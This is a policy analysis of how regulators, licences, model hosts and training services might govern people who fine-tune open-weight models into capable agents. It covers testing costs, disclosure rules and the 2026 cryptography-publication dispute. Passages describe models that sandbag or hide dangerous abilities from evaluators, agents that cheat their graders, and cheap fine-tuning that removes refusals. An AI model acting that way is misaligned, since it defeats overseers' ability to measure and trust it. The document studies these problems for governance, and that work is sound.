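A full test takes time and expert staff. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an outside biology assessment of a closed OpenAI model that took 18 days from first access to final report. OpenAI supplied versions of the model with various safeguards removed. SecureBio found that an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening, and OpenAI corrected this before release. A small developer could not easily arrange such an assessment. DeepSWE's training cost about $18,000, and the attacker's budget that OpenAI assumed is more than 50 times that.

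Cheap screening followed by full tests would reduce the cost. Suppose that people publish 1,000 modified models and five are dangerous. A $100 screen flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the rest, or about 54 models, and a full test costs $50,000. The total is

1,000 × $100 + 54 × $50,000 ≈ $2.8 million

compared with $50 million for testing them all. These numbers are invented, but they show two likely problems. Only about one flagged model in 12 is dangerous, so many innocent developers would face a $50,000 bill unless a public laboratory or the original developer paid. And the screen misses a tenth of the dangerous models before the full tests have even begun.

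A good screen could start with the training tasks, which is roughly what Hacker and Holweg's scan does. Agentic RL also makes part of the measurement easier, because reward code already scores the model's attempts. Someone training a hacking agent knows throughout the run how often it succeeds. That score doesn't measure skills outside the training tasks, and it may be too high if the agent has learned to score well without completing them.

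### When a test understates what a model can do

A weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The zero was a measure of refusals, not of knowledge. Better tools and repeated attempts can raise scores as well. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, and independent attempts, an agent would succeed at least once in 100 tries with probability

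1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

Repeated attempts at a task are not independent, because a model tends to fail at the same point again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of professional-level hacking exercises. They note that so many attempts would be practical for an attacker searching public code for flaws, but risky against a live system that people are monitoring.

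Drawing out a model's full capabilities takes the same tacit knowledge as training it, so a small developer's own test will tend to understate what the model can do. The regulator can allow for this by setting a lower threshold, which causes more false alarms, or by having specialists do the testing. Europe is still deciding who would qualify as a specialist. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on evaluators' expertise and independence.

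Narrow agents are a different problem because general benchmarks dilute their gains. If 20 questions in a 1,000-question test concern hacking, and training raises the success rate on them from 10% to 80%, the total score rises by only 1.4 points. Tests should therefore cover the fields that the training tasks suggest, plus a few especially dangerous ones. A regulator would still miss a dangerous skill that nobody had thought to test for.

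A model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, or a modifier may have built it to do so. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes how a fine-tuned model can appear harmless under evaluation and show a dangerous ability only in conditions known to the attacker. Testers can respond by making the tests more realistic, inspecting the training data, and fine-tuning a copy to perform as well as it can on the tested skill. These methods work better when the model underperforms on its own than when a dishonest modifier chooses what the tester sees. Cryptographic proofs, which *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* discusses, could show that a particular private model obtained the reported score, but not that the tester had tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

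### When the result comes too late

With a capability-based trigger, unlike a compute threshold, no one knows before training whether the obligations will apply. For a modifier who plans to publish the weights, though, the upload matters most, so a test just before it is early enough. During training, the main dangers are that someone steals the weights or that the agent does damage inside the company.

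Developers can reduce this delay by testing intermediate versions and stopping when the score approaches the threshold. They can also notify the authority in advance if they plan to train on hacking or pathogen tasks. This notice would depend on the subject of the training rather than on a test result, so it would cover some agents that turn out to be harmless.

### Three modifiers compared

Three cases illustrate how the triggers differ. A hobbyist spends $580 training a small model on ordinary coding tasks. A cyber specialist spends $18,000 on a run the size of DeepSWE's, but with hacking tasks. A large company trains an office agent with three times the compute used to train its base model, as Cursor seems to have done for coding.

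| Rule | Hobbyist | Cyber specialist | Large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | No duties | No duties | Duties, whatever the agent can do |
| Capability only | Must test, then no duties | Duties if the test covers hacking | Must test; duties only if the agent is dangerous |
| Compute **and** capability | No duties | No duties | Must test; duties only if the agent is dangerous |
| Compute **or** capability, with screening | Short form, then no duties | Full test, and duties if the agent is dangerous | Basic duties, and more if the agent is dangerous |

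A capability-only rule is the worst option for the hobbyist, because the test could cost many times as much as the training. Screening removes most of that burden if the form is about the training tasks and takes minutes to fill in. A broad scan like Hacker and Holweg's would restore some of it, since a hobbyist would have to consider every way the model might harm anyone.

The specialist's case shows why it matters whether a rule requires both high compute and dangerous capability or just one of them. Heim and Koessler want compute to act as a first filter and capability tests to decide the rest, so the heaviest duties would apply only to models that meet both conditions. That is reasonable for models trained from scratch, because the most dangerous abilities have tended to need a lot of compute. But it misses a modifier who starts from a strong open model and adds a small amount of specialised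 training. Only a rule under which capability alone triggers the duties would cover the specialist.

The large company is a reason to keep a compute threshold as well. Some of a provider's duties under the AI Act, such as the copyright policy and the summary of training content, have little to do with danger, so a test of hacking ability can't determine whether they should apply.

An "or" rule with screening therefore handles all three cases best, if the screen is short and somebody pays for the full tests. It still depends on the specialist answering the form honestly, which a criminal would not do. The specialists who comply will mostly be security firms. For them, a duty to protect the weights and check who is buying would make more sense than a ban on release, which would also hurt defenders.

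## Licences, model hosts, rented training and procurement

A security firm that trains a hacking agent from an open model accepts a licence, downloads the weights from a model host, may rent chips, and needs customers. The licensor, the model host, the chip owner and the customers can all set conditions, even where no law puts duties on people who modify models.

### What licences ask of a modifier

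Permissive licences such as MIT, which DeepSeek chose for R1, require little more than keeping the copyright notice. Users may train the model further, keep the result secret and sell it. Meta's Llama licences add an acceptable-use policy that forbids, among other things, writing malware and developing weapons. The licence for BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, also requires anyone who passes on a modified copy to impose the same use restrictions on the next user.

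Moonshot's licences are mainly about credit and money. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one added condition, that the largest commercial users display the model's name. The licence in *Kimi K3* keeps that condition and adds another for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million from all sources over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Selling access includes selling fine-tuning as well as answers, so the clause covers companies that run RL for customers.

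| Licence | Condition for large companies | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek-R1) | None | None |
| Kimi K2 | Display "Kimi K2" above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | None |
| Kimi K3 | Display "Kimi K3" above the same levels; separate agreement for sellers of model access | Obey the law |
| Llama 4 | Separate licence above 700 million monthly users | List of forbidden uses |

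Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The clause has not kept K3 off such platforms. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies offering the model through the OpenRouter marketplace on the day Moonshot released the weights, most at Moonshot's own price.

Even the simpler K2 clause is hard to interpret. Maffulli (2025) raised it on an open-source licensing mailing list in *A new kind of badgeware license?*. In reply, Duan (2025) asked whether the clause covers a company's product if the company uses Kimi only to clean data for training its own model, what counts as a derivative work, and who counts the monthly users when a licensee can sublicense the model. The data question matters for agents because a developer can train one on Kimi's trajectories without using Kimi's weights.

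A developer could add identity checks or limits on seriously dangerous uses and still keep the AI Act's open-source exemption. The Act also lets a licence require credit for the original developer. K3, by contrast, doesn't qualify for the exemption because Moonshot requires a separate agreement for large companies, and its only safety-related term is the duty to obey the law.

Safety terms in a licence would mostly bind people who already intend to obey them. To enforce a licence, the developer has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and sue them in a country whose courts will help. The legal basis is also uncertain, because copyright in many countries protects only what a human author created, and training produces weights automatically. A contract is an alternative, but it is hard to enforce against someone who got the weights from a third party and never accepted the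 terms. A criminal group that trains a hacking agent for its own use has little to fear from a lawsuit by Meta, whereas a company with a product, customers and a bank account has much more to lose.

### The dispute over Composer 2

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that the model was built from Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, a developer called Fynn found out within hours by routing the editor's traffic through a program that displayed each request. One request contained an internal model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for the previous version, Composer 1.5, and quickly blocked it again.

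Tech Newsday's *Cursor's Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* reports that Moonshot initially raised concerns about a licence breach. Cursor's reported revenue was above $20 million a month, and its interface did not mention Kimi. On March 20, however, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that the company used K2.5 through Fireworks AI's hosted RL and inference platform under an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger said that not naming the base model had been a mistake and promised to name it next time.

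No court decided whether Cursor had broken the licence. The companies have not published their agreement, so it is unclear whether that agreement replaced the duty to display Kimi's name or Moonshot chose not to enforce it. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not have been meeting that duty at first. Moonshot's later licence for K3 would make a similar case easier to settle, because it waives both special conditions for anyone who uses the model through a certified partner.

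The dispute shows how a licence can work between two businesses that want to keep dealing with each other, but it is less encouraging as a model for safety enforcement. The evidence came from an internal name that Cursor had forgotten to hide, and only Moonshot could decide whether to pursue the matter. If the licence had banned training on hacking tasks, anyone the resulting agent attacked would probably have had no right to enforce the ban.

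### What model hosts check

Hugging Face is the main site for downloading open models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of more than two million public models there by 2025. The site scans uploaded files for malware, leaked passwords and a file format that can run hidden code when opened. These checks protect the person who downloads a model but do not measure whether the model can attack somebody else. The weights of a hacking agent look much like those of any other model.

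Uploaders can also gate a model, requiring users to log in, share their contact details and accept terms before downloading it. The uploader can approve requests automatically or one at a time. Gating could give a developer a list of people likely to modify its model, but it is optional, and one approved user can post an ungated copy.

Hugging Face's content rules forbid some kinds of material, and its staff can remove a model after a complaint. In 2022 the company disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which its maker had trained on posts from a message board known for abuse. But the site hosts many models whose makers advertise that they have removed the original model's refusals, so the company does not remove models for weakened safeguards alone.

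When one host removes a model, users often upload it to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image models, banned models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where users had re-uploaded them. A developer can also avoid hosts. The French company Mistral released its first models in 2023 as links for BitTorrent, a system in which users download files from one another.

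A host could test models before listing them, but even at $100 per model, testing two million models would cost $200 million. It would be cheaper to test only models that attract many downloads or whose descriptions mention hacking or biology. That would reduce accidental spread, but someone could avoid testing by writing a bland description, at least until the model attracted many downloads.

### What a hosted training service can see

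Customers who rent only chips run the training themselves. The cloud company can see the customer's account, how heavily the chips are used and how much data moves, but usually not the tasks the model is trained on. Hosted RL services run more of the training process, so they can see more of it.

Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, divides the work between the customer and the host:

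1. The customer picks an open-weight model, and Thinking Machines loads it on its own chips.
2. The customer's program asks the model for its next action and carries out that action in an environment on the customer's computer.
3. Reward code, also on the customer's computer, scores the attempt.
4. The customer sends back the text of the attempt with numbers that say how strongly to reinforce it.
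5. Thinking Machines calculates the change and updates a small set of added weights, leaving the original model as it was. The customer can download the result.

The host never needs the environment or the reward code, but it handles the trajectories, which for a hacking agent would contain scans, exploits and stolen test passwords. Prime Intellect's hosted training can reveal more to the host, because the customer supplies an environment that packages tasks with their graders. Fireworks had an intermediate role in Composer 2. It generated the rollouts, which required each new version of the weights, while Cursor ran the training.

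These companies could therefore look for dangerous training in a way that a licensor or a download site cannot. They could check trajectories automatically, as chatbot companies check conversations, and stop a run partway through. But customers pay for confidentiality, and a trajectory from a legitimate security test looks much like one from an attacker's practice. Cloud companies' terms generally forbid illegal use, which leaves most of these judgements to the companies. Thinking Machines vetted Tinker's early customers, then opened the service to everyone in December 2025.

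Some proposals would require hosts to check who their customers are, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule. The cloud bill for a training run the size of DeepSWE's would be unremarkable, so a host would need to ask what the training tasks are about as well as who the customer is.

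### Who can train without a host

No published count shows what share of modifiers could train on their own hardware. The answer depends mostly on the size of the model. Ordinary training of all the weights takes roughly

memory ≈ 16 bytes × number of parameters

for the weights, the calculated changes and the running averages that steady the updates. Long rollouts need more on top. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the minimum number of chips is:

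| Model | Memory | H200s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 128 gigabytes | 1 |
| 32 billion parameters | 512 gigabytes | 4 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 45 terabytes | About 320 |

Training only a small set of added weights, as Tinker does, takes far less memory. An eight-billion-parameter model then fits on a good gaming graphics card, though RL on it would be slow. Most people who fine-tune small models could probably do it without a host, but very few could fine-tune K3 that way. Rules for hosted training would therefore work best for the most capable open models and become less effective as small models improve.

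### Making the original developer responsible

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways for governments to deal with risky modifications to AI models. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, make the original developers reduce the risks that modifiers create, or rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability for harm.

Direct rules on people who modify models let a regulator act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer. They also cover a large and varied group, many of whom could not afford to comply or would ignore the rules. Liability avoids that compliance burden and can cover dangers nobody foresaw, but it applies only after harm occurs, and victims may struggle to prove that a developer was careless.

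Duties on original developers keep the number of regulated companies small. Williams and colleagues list several, and concede that many would be impractical for open models. How each duty works suggests which ones would survive the release of the weights:

| Duty on the original developer | Fine-tuning through its own service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test likely modifications before release | Yes | Yes |
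| Leave a safety margin for modifications | Yes | Yes |
| Forbid dangerous modifications in the licence | Yes | Only if someone finds the breach |
| Check who the customers are | Yes | Only for gated downloads |
| Cap fine-tuning, for example at 10% of the original compute | Yes | No |
| Watch training data and cut off access | Yes | No |

The 10% cap would have stopped Composer 2 but not DeepSWE. Williams and colleagues also warn that strict duties could lead developers to ban useful modifications or keep customers' records for long periods. A developer might evade the rules by having a subsidiary do the forbidden fine-tuning.

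They recommend starting with voluntary guidance, then placing duties on original developers, and regulating modifiers directly only if harm continues. The rules for modifiers would apply when the original model was already regulated and the modifier had knowingly weakened its safeguards or had other reason to expect an unacceptable risk. The modifier would have to register and show either that the risk was acceptable or that new safeguards had reduced it. A modifier might be exempt if the original developer had shown that the model was harmless even without safeguards, as OpenAI tried to show for gpt-oss.

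Williams and colleagues' approach focuses on knowledge and risk, so it would cover someone who cheaply trained a hacking agent if the base model was regulated. They leave model hosts out of their analysis, except to note that governments could encourage hosts to adopt guidance.

### The objection that restriction misses fine-tuning

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting the distribution of weights doesn't fix the main weakness, which is that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training. In an experiment Gomes cites, researchers did this to the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples and less than $0.20 of fine-tuning through OpenAI's service. The attack also worked on the open Llama 2. Keeping weights private therefore doesn't remove the danger if customers can still fine-tune the model. Gomes adds that restrictions push users toward smuggled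 chips and unmonitored services, and deprive poorer countries of models they could never train themselves.

The experiment is good evidence that closed models need protection against fine-tuning. How a model is distributed can still make a difference, because OpenAI can screen the examples or block the customer. The experiment also covers only the removal of refusals. Teaching a model to complete long attacks takes suitable tasks, working graders and much more compute, which gives a host more to notice.

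Gomes proposes that new AI chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set amount of compute, and lose some of their abilities if they fail to report periodically. This could reveal a run on a modifier's own hardware, which no licence or host can do. But older chips without these controls would keep working for years, and manufacturers would have to agree to build the controls into new ones. A compute threshold would also miss the twenty-cent attack that the argument began with, unless it was so low that almost every experiment produced a record.

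### Barring Chinese models from federal contracts

Governments can also use their purchasing to influence those who modify models. On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published a report with 12 recommendations. One would bar models developed in China from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Others would fund an American open-weight programme and create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product.

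The inquiry began in April with letters to companies including Cursor's owner, Anysphere, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The chairs' foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), gives several reasons for concern:

- **Removal:** Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese telephone equipment, and modified copies of a model are harder to trace than radios.
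- **Dependence:** Chinese developers sell at a loss with state support and have begun to tighten their licences, as Moonshot did with K3.
- **Copying:** federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs.
- **Hidden behaviour:** ordinary tests may not detect how a Chinese model differs from others.
- **Cyberattack:** an attacker who breached several South Korean banks this autumn used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

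The concerns about removal and hidden behaviour support a purchasing ban fairly well, since an agency has good reason to avoid components it cannot inspect or easily replace. The bank attacks do not support one, because federal purchasing rules don't affect criminals. Copying is also a weak reason, since a contractor that downloads weights for free usually pays the Chinese developer nothing. Weights on an American server do not send data to China by themselves, unlike DeepSeek's own app. Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’* reported that the app's data transfers were the main worry when a House committee suggested a similar ban in April 2025.

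A ban would have to define what counts as a Chinese-developed model. Cursor, an American company, did most of the training behind Composer 2, but the model began as Kimi. If the definition covers any model built on a Chinese one, contractors would have to stop using Composer, or Cursor would have to retrain it from another base. Retraining was a poor option in March 2026, when VentureBeat described the Western alternatives as surprisingly thin. It noted that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion parameters for each token, against Kimi K2.5's 32 billion. Amazon released Ergo 11 days after the chairs' report. On Raschka's index, Ergo is 84 days further behind the closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro, a rough indication of how much general ability a contractor would now give up.

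The rule would also classify modifiers by the base model's country of origin, regardless of what they trained it to do. A hacking agent built on Ergo would pass, but an office agent built on Qwen would not. Some companies might quietly keep using banned models. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that Gomes cites, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited.

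The recommendation has no legal force, but the government has other ways to act on it. *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) reported in July that the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, was taking comments on a draft rule for language models. A bill that advanced in September takes a softer approach and would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

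The bill of materials may be the most useful part of the chairs' plan for governing modifiers in general. It would have required Cursor to name Kimi K2.5 before selling Composer 2 to an agency, so nobody would have needed to intercept Cursor's traffic to find out. A contractor that lies to the government about its product also risks heavy damages under the False Claims Act, which lets insiders sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. That risk deters lying even when an agency cannot trace a model's origin from its weights, but it does not apply to modifiers who never sell to the government.

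## Required disclosure of training methods and restraint in publishing them

The House chairs' bill of materials would show an agency which model an agent started from, but not which tasks the developer trained it on or what the reward code counted as success. Those details can show that a developer accidentally rewarded cheating or had the agent practise break-ins, but they can also help somebody else train a dangerous agent. Regulators and the public therefore have good reasons to want the details, even though a cautious developer has good reasons to withhold them. The law can reduce this conflict by requiring developers to disclose the details to an official but not to the public.

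### What European regulators and customers receive

The AI Act requires different documents for different readers. According to the European Commission, the provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation covering its architecture, training process, data, compute and energy use. The AI Office can request this documentation, and national authorities must request it through the AI Office. Companies that build products on the model automatically receive a separate document covering the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements, and the type and origin of its training data. The provider must also publish a summary of the training content.

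Annex XI of the Act, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, requires the provider to explain its training methods, its main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". It does not mention RL environments or rewards, but in agentic RL the reward code largely determines what the model is optimised for, so a provider should at least describe its rewards. The annex also covers how the provider obtained and selected its data. Task descriptions plausibly count as data, while sandboxes and graders are closer to software.

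The voluntary Code of Practice turns this list into a form, with suggested lengths of about 400 words for the training process and 200 for the reasons behind the main choices. A provider could write that it trained the model by RL on software tasks and used test suites as graders. An official reading this would not know whether the graders ever accepted an empty patch. DeepSeek's public account of how it builds and repairs coding tasks is probably more detailed than anything the form requires.

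Providers of systemic-risk models that follow the code also send the AI Office a report on each model, covering its training method and intended behavior. If the documents are not enough, Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission demand more information and evaluate the model, with access to source code if necessary. Reward code is source code, but a provider might argue that it is not part of the finished model. Open-source providers that qualify for the exemption don't have to write the technical documentation.

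The public summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but the Commission designed its template mainly to show where content came from, such as public datasets, scraped websites, users or other AI models. If a company wrote its own set of hacking tasks, the summary might describe them in only one sentence under "other sources".

### What California makes public

SB 53 requires reports on risks and safeguards, so a developer can comply without describing its environments or rewards. The developer may also remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then tell readers what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

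Another California law, AB 2013, applies to many more people who fine-tune models. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI that Californians can use have had to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, the number and types of data points, and whether they used synthetic data. The law has no compute threshold and applies to anyone whose fine-tuning materially changes a system's performance. A public release of an agent trained at the scale of DeepSWE could therefore fall under it, although a run of that size is far too small for the EU's one-third rule. xAI challenged the law in court in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to give away trade secrets.

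| Duty | Who gets the information | Environments and tasks | Reward design |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act technical documentation | AI Office, on request | Tasks described as data; environments unclear | In general terms |
| AI Act information for downstream companies | Companies that build on the model | Type and origin of data | Not covered |
| AI Act public summary | Everyone | Source of the content | Not covered |
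| Code of Practice form | Mainly the AI Office | Short description | Short description |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act reports | Everyone, with redactions | Not covered | Not covered |
| AB 2013 summary | Everyone | High-level summary of datasets | Not covered |

A company could therefore meet all these routine duties without letting anyone outside see a single environment or a line of reward code.

Voluntary disclosure does not reliably fill the gap. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, the page where a developer describes a model, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. But a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its card covered governance, so demand from users does not seem to produce better documentation. Chae and colleagues counted keywords to measure this coverage, which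 is a rough method. They propose a standard "safety card" that would name the other models that influenced a model and explain where its trained behaviour came from. For an agent, that could include whether another AI system graded its work.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the best-known case for restraint in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They argued that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about publication from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders because someone can write a patch and users can install it. AI research may instead reveal a method of attack that no patch can fix. If a program can imitate anyone's voice, for example, people have to change how much they trust a telephone call, which takes much longer than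 a software update.

Whether publication increases or reduces misuse depends, in their account, on several things:

- whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway
- whether attackers have the skill and resources to use it
- how much effort defenders would put into a solution once they knew
- whether a good solution exists
- how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it

The answers to these questions depend on the part of the training recipe. Withholding an algorithm such as GRPO would achieve nothing, since attackers already have it. Hacking environments could help both attackers and defenders, but defenders who used them to find flaws would then have to write patches and persuade people to install them. A grader built from an expert's virus protocol is much less useful to ordinary defenders.

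Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, a developer who cites the benefits of disclosure in computer security has to explain what the patch would be. The framework doesn't produce a number, and it doesn't settle disagreements about whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe did not conclude that researchers should generally publish less.

### The staged release of GPT-2

A year earlier, in February 2019, OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version with 124 million. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model in November.

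Outsiders made their own copies without waiting for OpenAI. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced one in June but decided not to release it after discussing the matter with OpenAI. In August, two graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, which had taken about $50,000 of cloud computing. The restraint OpenAI had appealed for lasted about six months.

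OpenAI used the time to let outside researchers study the model. In a survey at Cornell University, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. That small difference made releasing the full model easier to justify. By November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated GPT-2's danger, attracted publicity and kept academics away from a useful model. The absence of misuse doesn't show whether they were right, because either the delay worked or GPT-2 was never dangerous. Staged release is still attractive when nobody knows how dangerous something is, since each stage provides evidence before the next. A developer of RL environments could do something similar by publishing simple tasks first and watching what people trained with them.

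### Replication, scrutiny and power

The opposing case starts from the fact that researchers make mistakes, which outsiders can find only if they can repeat the work. For example, Yu and colleagues made five corrections to DeepSeek's published method. If they had kept the corrections private, other groups would have had to find them again.

How much outsiders need to see depends on the claim. The cryptographer Matthew Green makes this point about AI-discovered attacks on encryption in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). If an attack recovers secret keys in a few hours, the discoverer can share the program and anyone can see that it works. A claim to have made another attack somewhat faster is harder to check. Even when a computer has verified a proof, an expert still has to check that the theorem states the right thing.

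Claims about agents also differ in how easily they can be checked. Anyone who downloads an open-weight agent can check its benchmark score, but checking that the developer never rewarded it for deceiving a grader requires the reward code and a fair sample of trajectories. An outside examiner could do this, though one whom the developer selects and pays has less reason to be thorough.

Secrecy also concentrates power. If only a few companies and agencies know how to train the most capable agents, they decide who else may learn, and others cannot easily challenge their reasons. Publishing the methods does not remove this inequality, because a university that knows them still lacks a large company's chips. This objection applies much more strongly to permanent secrecy about general methods than to withholding a working exploit until users have installed the fix.

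### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

The American government and the leading AI companies are now having this argument about encryption. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so the company published both. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), welcomed the timing because the internet was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Flaws are easier to fix before a scheme is in wide use.

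Later findings did affect encryption in use. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to them and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies had said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

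By then, the NSA had reportedly gone beyond asking for careful disclosure. It wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who said that Google had also paused. One of them said that Anthropic had been holding back since October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, considers it unclear whether every company complied, and the joint statement announced no pause.

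The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research but not to caution in publishing it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports coordinating with security agencies and giving defenders time before disclosure. But people trust encryption because experts have spent decades trying to break it in public, and no country can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within its borders. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited the article in their statement, also have a commercial interest in continuing their work.

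According to Geo News, the NSA is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, a right to see significant findings first, and limits on what customers' models can do. It is unclear whether these would be legal requirements. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. One source said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, when some estimates have Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Another warned that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government should decide who sees such findings.

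History partly supports both sides. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a form of public-key encryption in 1973, and three academics published essentially the same idea four years later. But IBM researchers knew of a powerful code-breaking technique called differential cryptanalysis by 1974, kept it secret after discussions with the NSA, and stayed ahead of the public for about 15 years. AI probably shortens such leads. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses within months of each other, although they have not disclosed whether they found the same ones.

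The companies and agencies warned the public without publishing the attack. Anyone responsible for a computer system now knows to move to post-quantum encryption, and does not need to understand the flaw to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027. Rivals also now know that there is a flaw to find, but without the announcement few defenders would have hurried.

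Developers of agents could copy part of this approach. A company that trains a surprisingly good hacking agent can announce what the agent can do, warn the makers of vulnerable software and keep the training tasks private. But the problem is harder to fix than in encryption, where new standards can replace the weak mathematics. An agent that is generally good at finding flaws will find more after people have fixed the first ones.

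Goldwasser's distinction between research and disclosure is useful here too. A ban on studying hacking agents would also stop developers from learning how dangerous their own models could become, which OpenAI did by fine-tuning gpt-oss before release. A limit on publishing the tasks would still allow that work.

The dispute also makes the worry about power more concrete. VandeHei likens the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of those models. VandeHei approves of how the government handled the encryption problem, and the government may well be right. But outsiders can't judge restrictions they don't know about, and a company that disagreed with them would struggle to seek public support.

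### Dividing up one agent-training report

Suppose a security firm trains an agent from an open-weight model, using 3,000 ordinary repair tasks and 500 hacking tasks, and writes a complete account of the work. The details in that account would be typical of agent training. For each one, the firm can ask what an attacker would gain from it, who needs it to do their job, and whether a summary would be enough.

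| Item | Who gets it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and total compute | Public | Customers and regulators need it; an attacker gains almost nothing |
| Algorithm and settings | Public | Close equivalents are already available |
| Ordinary repair tasks and their graders | Public | Useful for replication and little help with attacks |
| Number and general subject of the hacking tasks | Public | Shows what the firm trained for without supplying the tasks |
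| Hacking environments and reward code | Vetted researchers | Defenders can train with them, but so could attackers |
| Ways the agent cheated its graders | Public, after fixes | Other developers probably have the same faults |
| Results of capability tests | Summary to the public, details to the regulator | The details can show which attacks work best |
| Full list of task sources, with a sample of trajectories | Regulator | Lets an official check the firm's account |
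| Working exploits for flaws that nobody has fixed | No one, except the maker of the affected software | Each extra copy adds risk until a patch exists |
| Clients' passwords and private records | No one | No reader needs them, and the firm should delete them |

The reward code is the hardest item to classify. A program that checks whether an agent reached a certain file on a test network reveals very little, but a grader that gives partial credit for every step of a long attack is close to an instruction manual. The firm could publish the simple graders and share the detailed ones only with vetted researchers.

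Another problem is that the ordinary tasks are commercially valuable. The table lists them for public release because they are safe to publish, but no existing law would require the firm to release them. Requiring publication would discourage companies from paying for good tasks, and a regulator could probably learn what it needs from a private sample.

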